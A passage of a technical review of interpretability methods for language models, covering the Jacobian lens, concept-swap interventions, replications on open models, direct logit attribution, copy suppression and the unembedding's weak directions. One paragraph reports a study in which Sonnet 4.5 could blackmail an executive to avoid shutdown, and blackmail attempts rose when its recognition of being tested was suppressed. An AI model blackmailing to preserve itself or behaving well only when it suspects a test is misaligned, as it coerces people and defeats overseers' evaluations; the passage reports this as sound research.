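For example, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", intermediate layers gave "spider".

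The order of the readings can also match the order of a calculation. Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate value 21 reached the top of the readings at a depth of around 71, 42 followed about eight points later, and 49 appeared there only in the final layers. Replacing activations showed that the same depths mattered for the answer, so the sequence is unlikely to come from the lens alone.

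The reason the early readings are noise is less clear. Either the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they hold such content but the averaged derivative fails to decode it across so many layers. One measurement that doesn't use the lens suggests that something changes at a depth of about 38. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually shifted the proportions. As the proportions shifted, the state in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about 38 onwards it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly. This supports a real change in how the model processes its input, but the earlier layers could still hold content that a better lens would read.

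For the same reason, the J-lens can't show whether the early layers make a bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen found most of the weights in their bigram subnetworks in the first feed-forward layer, well inside the range of layers where the J-lens gives noise.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. They took the lens vectors of the two concepts, $v_s$ and $v_t$, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and found the two coefficients $c$ that best describe the state in terms of these vectors. They then exchanged the coefficients and left the rest of the state alone:

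$$x' = x + V(\tilde{c} - c) ,$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two entries in the opposite order. If the coefficients are 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 4. After this swap, the model gave 6 as the number of legs instead of 8.

Other directions might work just as well, so a success like this doesn't show that the lens vectors are special. The researchers also obtained vectors for concepts without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the state just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that lens vectors can describe and a remainder.

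The split needs a restriction because there are more tokens than dimensions, and the lens vectors together can describe almost any state. The researchers allowed only a few lens vectors at a time (16 here, and usually no more than 25), with no negative coefficients. They call the set of states that can be written this way the J-space.

In the first test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, it had to answer a question that required an unstated intermediate concept, such as the spider. The concept vectors for the second test came from averaging states over several prompts that imply the same concept.

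| What the researchers swapped | Naming test: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning test: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coefficients held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is partly true by construction, because the method selects directions that affect which words the model outputs. The reasoning result is better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the lens coefficients in later layers.

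In the reasoning test, a swap could also succeed because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which is hard to explain if both swaps work through the answer.

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming test and about 10–15% in the reasoning test. For ordinary residual-stream states, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The J-lens therefore reads a small part of the state that has a large effect on tasks like these, while most of the variation between states lies outside that part.

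Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) see close parallels but also clear differences, such as the lack of self-sustaining activity.

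### Readings that the model does not use

A concept can appear in the readings without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, one in Spanish, and replaced the lens vector for each passage's language with another language's. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that the Spanish passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish.

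The language's name appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks. The readings were accurate each time, but only the swaps showed which tasks depended on the information being read.

The lens can also show nothing when the model has the information, so an empty reading is poor evidence that the information is absent. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. During this task, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

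In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for the model's ten most likely output tokens. With the widest range, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate concept, but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on extracting answers from a text. At most positions in ordinary text, next-token predictions changed much less than on the reasoning questions. This fits the idea that routine predictions, perhaps including those from bigram statistics, reach the output by other routes, although they did not test bigrams separately.

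Interventions are harder to interpret when the model then writes a long reply. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" removed, the share of replies calling the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 replies. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour.

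Nanda points out that the intervention may work more simply, by stopping the model from writing these words, since a reply that never mentions a test is likely to continue differently. He still expects some real effect, because the model had not attempted blackmail even in replies that did not mention a test. His objection applies to lens vectors in general, because the method defines them by their effect on the words the model writes.

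### The three lenses compared

An appendix to the paper compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt requires a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers checked how high each lens ranked this concept in its best layer, and combined the results into a score that gives most credit for ranking it first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, but substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing from the association and rhyme prompts. In those two sets, the next token at the position being read was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token revealed little.

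| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map applied to the state | None | Affine map fitted to the final output | Average derivative |
| Readings when the model reaches "red" through "Mars" | Fragments below a depth of 58, later "Mars", then "red" | "red" from a depth of 38 | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Finding unstated intermediate concepts | Between the other two | Worst | Best |
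| Matching the model's next-token distribution | Between the other two in most layers | Best | Worst in most layers |

The last two rows rank the lenses in opposite orders, as one would expect if predicting the next token and being disposed to say a word are different things. But the prompts also favour the J-lens over the tuned lens. The concept was never the model's answer, so a lens that gave the correct answer got no credit for it. The score also doesn't count irrelevant words in the readings. It measures how often a lens finds a concept the researchers already expect, not how often the readings would mislead someone without that knowledge.

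The intervention results depend less on how the researchers scored the readings. Measured by KL divergence, removing the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept on the multi-step questions changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often in all three model sizes tested.

In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, up to a depth of about 33, the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, so its matrix $A_\ell$ does very little. Without the added vector $b_\ell$, the two lenses give almost identical readings. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. If the same is true of Pythia-6.9B, the frequent tokens that Gupta and colleagues decoded from its early layers are mostly the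 lens's average output, not the model's initial predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the J-lens. Their standard version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Holding the attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives sometimes made the interventions stronger. None of these choices changed the results much, and ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses.

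Leaving out the later target positions mattered more. Nanda points out that versions measuring the effect only at the same position did just slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for words the model may produce later, and less from correcting the drift in coordinates between layers.

### The GPT-2 result and token frequency

In an informal test on GPT-2, which a self-described beginner published online, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium-sized one. The test measured how high each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens typically ranked it between 1 and 43, while the J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers.

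This is consistent with the results on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was also the worst at matching the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. A second measure, closer to the purpose of the J-lens, used one layer of the small model to predict the tokens one to five positions later, and the J-lens again did worse. But a state can make the model more likely to say "basketball" without making "basketball" the best guess for any particular position. Neither measure covered unstated intermediate concepts, so the main claim for the J-lens remains untested on GPT-2.

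The beginner's results do show that the rank of the next token can be a misleading measure. The vector $\beta$ in GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a constant to each token's logit, which is the same for both lenses. These constants had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so both lenses get some predictions right by favouring common tokens. Removing the constants worsened the typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, which is worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ranking of GPT-2's vocabulary. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

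In another variation, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all filler such as commas and spaces.

Skipping the first 32 positions of each text also improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. The first few tokens often have unusually large vectors, which can distort the average.

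### Replication on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 texts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions. They had to write new prompts for the comparison because Qwen could not do all the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 can.

The results were mixed. The lens found the intermediate concepts in the multilingual and misspelling prompts, and swapping them changed the answers. The lens scored poorly on word associations, but Nanda counts this as a success because relevant words ranked high and his test accepted only one answer. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to the weaker model.

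Swaps on multi-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always had a stronger effect than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris are related, so swapping "France" also changes "Paris". The test on Qwen therefore does not show that the model first works out the country and then its capital. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference in depth between the two swaps makes Nanda's explanation less likely. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but thinks the lens is better at suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than at confirming them.

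Unexpectedly, Nanda's team also found that the lens often gave Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous text, such as a pun or a line of verse without context. Subtracting these tokens' lens vectors from the state made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, but removing the state's components along those vectors had little effect. The team had also chosen the prompts because the lens showed these tokens strongly on them. Nanda describes the finding as preliminary.

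Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, compare the J-lens with the logit lens on four open models, and they fixed their hypotheses and layers before the main tests. They asked questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as Spain in "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" After the model answered correctly, three scripted speakers gave the same wrong answer, and the model had to answer again. Ni and Zou then looked for the original intermediate concept in cases where the model had adopted the wrong answer.

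Their score is the share of readings with this concept among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated concept:

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens | Lens that ranks the concept further above the unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | J-lens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 | Logit lens, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 | J-lens |

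Ni and Zou chose layers for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama where the J-lens did better than the logit lens on separate development questions, so the comparison in these models can show only that the advantage persists when the model gives in. Gemma is the fairest test of the four models because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens results.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the cut-off of 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the J-lens had a clear advantage in only two of the four models. With a cut-off of 10, the J-lens score fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the others. In the second-to-last layers of Qwen3.6-27B, both lenses found the concept about equally well. The J-lens can thus reveal a concept in layers where the logit lens ranks it too low to notice, but the logit lens output often contains some trace of it.

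When Ni and Zou hid Llama's own first answer from it, its score among cases where it gave in rose from 0.03 to 0.25, so the low score does not mean that the model had lost the concept.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the concept could still affect the answer. Adding its J-lens vector to the state brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated concept. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%. The vector had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama, although Gemma's readings contained the concept about as often as those of Qwen3.6-27B. They call these interventions exploratory because they chose the strength after seeing which worked best.

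The averaged derivative also has uses beyond reading single words. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines the lens vectors of words that express doubt and subtracts those of words that express certainty. This gives directions for four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and missing information, without any training on correct and incorrect answers. They report that pushing a model along these directions makes it hesitate even on simple questions. They also report that their uncertainty score predicts errors better than established methods in three reasoning models. The score multiplies the J-lens signal by the average entropy of the model's output probabilities, so its accuracy does not show how much the J-lens contributes by itself.

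## Splitting one prediction into the contributions of components

A lens decodes the whole residual stream at one layer, so if it gives "Paris", we can't tell from that output which attention heads or feed-forward layers are responsible. Direct logit attribution divides the final logits among these components. This is possible because the final residual stream is the sum of everything the model has written to it.

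Let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$ at the position where the model makes its prediction, counting the embedding as a component. Let $\hat{w}_b$ be token $b$'s row of $\hat{W}_U$, the unembedding after it has absorbed the linear parts of the final normalisation. The logit of $b$ is then

$$z_b = \sum_i \frac{\hat{w}_b \cdot c_i}{\sigma(x^L)} + \text{constant} .$$

Each term of the sum is a component's direct contribution, with $\sigma$ held fixed, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026).

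Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between two logits, such as those for "has" and "have" after a singular subject. This only requires replacing $\hat{w}_b$ with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows.

They also divide each attention layer's contribution among the positions it attends to, as path expansion does for one-layer models. In deeper models, the vector at a position is a mixture of several input tokens, so they also estimate each token's share of it. In their example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution is $10 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 6$. They tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule determines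 which word should decide the prediction, and it found that word more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The test assumes that the model follows the rule, but it might not in every sentence.

### Feed-forward vectors as lists of tokens

An analyst can also divide a feed-forward layer into its units, one for each entry of the longer vector inside it. The layer's output is

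$$f(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i , \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x) ,$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $v_i$ a column of the second, and $\phi$ the non-linear function. Only the number $m_i$ depends on the text. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding therefore gives one fixed ranking of the vocabulary for each unit, and the tokens at the top are those that the unit promotes when $m_i$ is positive.

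Geva and colleagues reported in 2021 that these vectors in the upper layers often resemble next-token distributions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) extended the claim to all layers. In 2023, Dar and colleagues applied the unembedding to model weights more widely. One vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and another has "which", "whose" and "whom".

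Geva and colleagues tested whether such lists are more than coincidence by asking graduate students to look for patterns among the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 120 vectors from GPT-2. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The vectors contain information about related tokens, but people also find patterns in the lists from random vectors. Whole feed-forward outputs were harder to interpret than single vectors. In GPT-2, only 11.8% of their top tokens fitted a pattern other than function words and punctuation.

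The vectors also affected the output as expected from their lists. Increasing the weight of ten of them in GPT-2 almost halved the toxicity of its text.

Later tests have found limits to the lists. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that a component's vector alone narrows down what the component contributes to only about a seventh of the vocabulary. Some tokens have large rows in the unembedding and rank high for almost any vector. Also, in newer models with gated feed-forward layers, the activation $m_i$ is negative for nearly half of the components behind a prediction, so those components promote the tokens at the bottom of their lists.

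Oskin therefore names each component by the predictions it contributes to most, out of 1.5 million. This produced a coherent set of tokens for 48% of the components in a small GPT-2-style model. Most of these components were in later layers, and their tokens formed grammatical categories, such as negated auxiliary verbs, more often than topics.

Even an accurate list of tokens can hide what they have in common, because near-synonyms have separate rows in the unembedding. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fits a sparse autoencoder to the rows of the unembedding and splits the difference between two logits among shared features, such as one for software defects.

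### Contributions that cancel

Suppose three components contribute +9, −7 and +1 to the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "London". The net difference is 3, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "London". The absolute values of the contributions add up to 17.

| Contribution | Share of the net, 3 | Share of the absolute total, 17 |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | 300% | 53% |
| −7 | −233% | 41% |
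| +1 | 33% | 6% |

One component is enough to reach 90% of the net total of 3, since 9 is more than 2.7, but this explanation leaves out the −7. Reaching 90% of the absolute total of 17 takes two components, because $9 + 7 = 16$ is more than 15.3. The second component is then counted as part of the reason for "Paris" even though it lowers the score for "Paris".

Oskin measured how much this matters in the GPT-2-style model, which has 12 blocks. The analysis counts every feed-forward unit and every channel of an attention head (one entry of the vector that a head moves between positions) as a component, 46,080 in all. These are the median numbers of components needed to reach 90% of a prediction's logit, over 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3:

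| Denominator | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute contributions | 23,971 |

The counts differ so much because most contributions cancel. The contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to a median of 20 times the net contribution in this model, and seven times across 18 models. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens, but they examined only the ten largest updates in each layer, and the cancellation may be less visible among those updates.

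Oskin concludes that the net is the right denominator and that a few dozen components carry a prediction. However, the 53 components are a smaller part of the computation than "90% of a prediction" suggests. If the negative contributions are 20 times the net, the positive ones must be 21 times the net, so a set that reaches 0.9 times the net contains only about 4% of the positive contributions. Without the rest, the negative contributions would far outweigh the positive ones.

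Thousands of other components also raise the predicted token's logit. The net count leaves them out because the remaining contributions, positive and negative together, add up to little. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the count by only 16–25%, which Oskin presents as a sign that the result is robust. But as a share of the positive contributions, the threshold rises only from about 4.3% to 4.7%.

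The count also depends on what the analyst treats as one component. When the analyst counts whole attention heads instead of channels, the median falls from 53 to 24 and attention's share of the components rises from 27% to 45%, because contributions within a head can cancel before they are counted.

Oskin attributes most of the cancelling contributions to carrying information between layers. The evidence is that a fixed linear map of the state entering a layer accounts for 74% of what the layer adds. That figure compares lengths, and as a share of squared length it is about 55%. A good linear fit doesn't establish that the layer only carries information, since a linear map can perform useful computation, as the tuned lens shows.

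### Which components a prediction needs

The strongest results in the preprint come from changing the model, and they don't rely on the 90% threshold. Oskin removed components in order of their contribution until the predicted token changed. Among the predictions that changed at all, the median number of components removed was 13. Removing the same number of components at random changed at most 5% of predictions.

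The opposite test was to search for a small set of components that could produce the token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The components in the set recomputed their outputs from what was left of the residual stream. A median of eight components was enough. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, the median ranged from two to 16. Eight random components never produced the token.

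The eight components with the highest direct contributions produced the token in only 7% of cases. Direct contribution is therefore a poor guide to which components can rebuild a prediction, probably because the highest contributors depend on others for their input. More than one set can also work. Starting the search from a different point gave sets of the same size, a fifth of which shared no component with the original sets. The model still processed the rest of the text normally, so eight components at one position are only part of the computation. Tracing a prediction back through all the layers shows that it depends on 1–3% of the model.

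This test also provides a small measurement of the direct path. In 12% of 150 predictions, the model produced the same token when every component at the position was set to zero, leaving only the token and position embeddings. Oskin excluded these cases because the predictions could not be attributed to any set of components.

### Components that erase

A component's direct contribution omits any effect it has through later components that read its output. In the example, suppose the second component's −7 comes from reading the first component's output and removing most of it. Without the first component, there would be nothing to remove, so the −7 would disappear too. The logit difference would then fall from 3 to 1, not to −6. The first component therefore has a total effect of only 2, although its direct contribution is 9.

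Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such erasure, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four blocks and a width of 512. They tracked how much of each component's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$, using the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} ,$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first block, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third block, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output.

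These six heads were responding to the first head's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads move between positions, the ratio stayed at 0.91. Across 30 texts, the first head's direct contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasure, which cancelled about 61% of the head's apparent effect on average.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which attribution would be misleading. The first head's output always points partly towards the unembedding rows of certain tokens, including "bottom". Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives the head substantial credit for favoring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the cupboard sentence. The contributions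 of four other highly ranked heads changed sharply in the same test.

They chose the tokens and prompts to produce this failure and studied one head in one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how often attribution fails this way. They recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers, because a contribution that is the same across all the prompts can't explain any particular answer.

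### Copy suppression

A later component can also respond to an earlier prediction without erasing the vector that produced it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks. In "All's fair in love and war", earlier components predict a second "love" after "and". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

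The weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits are lowered most. The researchers also used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the same token had the highest attention score. In both tests, they represented the attended token by the output of the first feed-forward layer instead of its raw embedding, which is consistent with the large change of coordinates that Chang and Bergen found in the first layer.

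GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the head could simply have been matching similar vectors. The match was much weaker with embeddings on both sides, so the head seems to respond specifically to predicted tokens. This is direct evidence that a later layer can use an intermediate prediction in roughly the coordinates that the logit lens decodes. But the head probably also uses other information, because keeping only the part of its queries along unembedding vectors preserved less of its behaviour.

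To find out how much of the head's work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except its negative effect on attended tokens that the logit lens ranked among the most strongly predicted. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}} = 76.9\% ,$$

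where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of what this head does on ordinary text, although the researchers can't predict exactly how strongly it will act in a given context.

A net count of the largest positive contributions would leave this head out, even though it improves the model's predictions. Oskin looked for components that suppress a particular rival token in a group of models that included GPT-2, and found none. The two results may be compatible, because Oskin chose rival tokens from pairs of contexts with the same last four tokens, and these rivals need not have appeared earlier in the text. Dividing a head into 64 channels also makes its combined effect harder to notice.

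### Attribution compared with ablation

If later components respond to earlier ones, removing a component (ablation) should give a different result from subtracting its contribution. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of their combined contributions. Oskin attributes the gap to self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for the missing ones. Some of the gap may come from the final normalisation, which divides by a smaller number when the residual stream shrinks.

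Copy suppression is one source of self-repair. When a text mentions John and Mary and then says "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", three heads in GPT-2 small copy "John" to the output. McDougall and colleagues removed all three and measured how the later heads' contributions changed. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because the prediction of "John" they normally suppress was weaker. Other heads began to promote "John" only after the removal.

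Ablation is also an imperfect measure of a component's importance. If a backup head takes over, removing the original head changes the prediction little, even though the model relied on that head in the unmodified run. Attribution describes what each component wrote in that run, while ablation describes how the model behaves when a component is removed.

Attribution and patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another text, often disagree about which components matter. *reward-lens* (2026) compares them in reward models, which replace the unembedding with a single vector that scores the quality of a text. The rank correlation between components' attributions and their patching effects was −0.28 in one test and 0.08 in another, each based on a single pair of texts. Late feed-forward layers had the largest attributions but almost no patching effect, while some early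 components had large patching effects and unremarkable attributions.

In Oskin's model, a component's share of the net contribution to a token's logit correlated at 0.60 with how much worse the model did without it. The analysis covered only components that often rank among the top contributors, so it omits early components that act mainly through others. Even among the components covered, late layers looked more important by attribution than by removal. The later half of the model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

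### Effects that pass through other components

An early component can strongly affect a prediction even if its own output adds nothing to the output token's logit. Oskin added small vectors to the residual stream and measured how the final state changed. For vectors added before layer 2, the cosine similarity between the added vector and the final change was only 0.11. Most of the change therefore came from later layers responding to the vector, and direct attribution leaves out those responses.

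Decoding through the unembedding can also miss links between components in the middle of the model. Oskin built a table for each layer to decode these components. Each entry averages, over many contexts, the input to the layer's feed-forward block when a given token is at a fixed position. The table requires no fitting and represents each token in that layer's own coordinates. When Oskin used the unembedding to decode what one component writes and the later layer's table to decode what a later component reads, the correlation was −0.02. Using the later layer's table for both raised it to +0.28, and the links beat a random control in 76% of cases.

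A correlation of 0.28 is modest, but a related test on single units gave a clearer difference. The unembedding recovered 7% of the eight tokens that most strongly activate a unit (chance is 1.6%), while the layer's table recovered 58.9% after correction for chance. Neither comparison depends on dividing by the net or the absolute total.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the indirect effects to the token list itself. They study sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers usually interpret by applying the unembedding directly to a feature's vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), for example, treats the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of the feature's role. Query Lens instead estimates how the logits change when the feature becomes slightly more active:

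$$W_U \left[ \prod_{k > \ell} (I + J^k_f)(I + J^k_a) \right] v ,$$

where $v$ is the feature's vector in layer $\ell$, and $J^k_a$ and $J^k_f$ are the derivatives of the attention and feed-forward layers in block $k$. The matrices for later blocks stand further to the left. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route from the feature to the output. The identity term is the direct effect, which is all that the logit lens includes.

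In one dimension, suppose that a feature directly adds 2 to a logit and a later layer removes 90% of it. The layer's derivative is −0.9, so the total effect is $(1 - 0.9) \times 2 = 0.2$. Query Lens includes the erasure that made attribution misleading in the four-block model. It resembles the Jacobian lens, but computes the derivatives on a particular text instead of averaging them over many.

Lee and colleagues tested the lists on features from four small models. They set each feature to fixed high values after 100 neutral phrases, recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the rankings, and counted how many of them each method had listed:

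| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Setting the feature to zero | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Query Lens did best in every model, and its advantage over the logit lens was larger in earlier layers. But it missed about 85–91% of the promoted tokens, and in the two largest models its confidence interval overlapped the logit lens's. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the test made large changes. The test may also be unfair to ablation, since setting a feature to zero measures its effect at its normal strength.

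A second version works backwards from a feature to the input tokens that activate it. In GPT-2 small, its lists contained 39.3% of the tokens on which the features were most active, compared with 7.8% when the researchers applied the embedding matrix directly. This gain is much larger than the first version's, so indirect effects seem especially important for finding what activates a feature.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace of the residual stream. To test this, they fitted rank-64 maps from feature vectors to the responses of later layers. The column spaces were similar only for maps to the same layer. But the column spaces of these maps contain the responses, not the part of the feature that the layer reads, so the result shows that each layer responds in its own subspace. Comparing the row spaces would be a better test of what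 each layer reads.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses "indirect effect" differently, to mean the whole change in the output from setting a feature to zero, including the direct effect.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Query Lens, arguing that direct effects give the clearest picture of a component's role. It measures the direct effect of one component on another by blocking the derivative's path through all the components between them. Keeping the effects separate helps when they cancel, because a total of 0.2 could come from a feature that barely affects the output or from one that adds 2 before a later head removes 1.8.

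## Information that the unembedding does not show

The lenses and direct logit attribution all end by multiplying by $W_U$. This matrix amplifies some directions of the residual stream and shrinks others almost to zero, so these methods miss whatever lies in the weak directions. Other information reaches the logits, but a list of the highest-ranked tokens doesn't show it.

### Strong and weak directions

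The singular value decomposition splits the action of $W_U$ into $d$ separate channels:

$$W_U\, x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i .$$

The vectors $v_i$ are mutually orthogonal directions in the residual stream, and the vectors $u_i$ are mutually orthogonal patterns over the vocabulary. All have length 1. The singular value $s_i$ is the factor by which $W_U$ scales the state's component along $v_i$. If the largest singular value is 20 and the smallest is 0.1, a component of length 1 changes the logits by a vector of length 20 along the direction with the largest value, and by a vector of length 0.1 along the direction with the smallest. Spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, a length of 0.1 changes each logit by about 0.0004.

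In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed the singular values of the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768. The values drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions with hardly any influence on the logits. This is surprising because the model has to fit about 50,000 tokens into 768 dimensions. The researchers suggest that dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, encourages this drop by making the model store information redundantly. Their explanation fits a comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, in which the version trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

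The size of this "effective null space" depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) counts 40 weak directions in GPT-2, or 5.2% of the width, and puts the share at 2.3% in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) takes the weakest 5% of directions. In LLaMa2 13B, one singular value is very large, and its direction mostly reflects token frequency. The rest form a long tail that falls only at the very end. By this measure, $W_U$ leaves far fewer directions free than one might expect from Elhage and colleagues' remark that unembeddings occupy a small fraction of the stream.

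It is less clear how much of a typical state lies in the weak directions. Cancedda divided the length of each state's component in the weakest 5% of directions by the length of the rest. In LLaMa2 13B, the average ratio over all tokens stayed below 0.75. At a ratio of 0.75, 36% of a state's squared length would lie in the weak directions, compared with 5% for a random vector. But 0.75 is only an upper limit on the average, so the usual share could be much smaller.

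### How a weak direction changes a prediction

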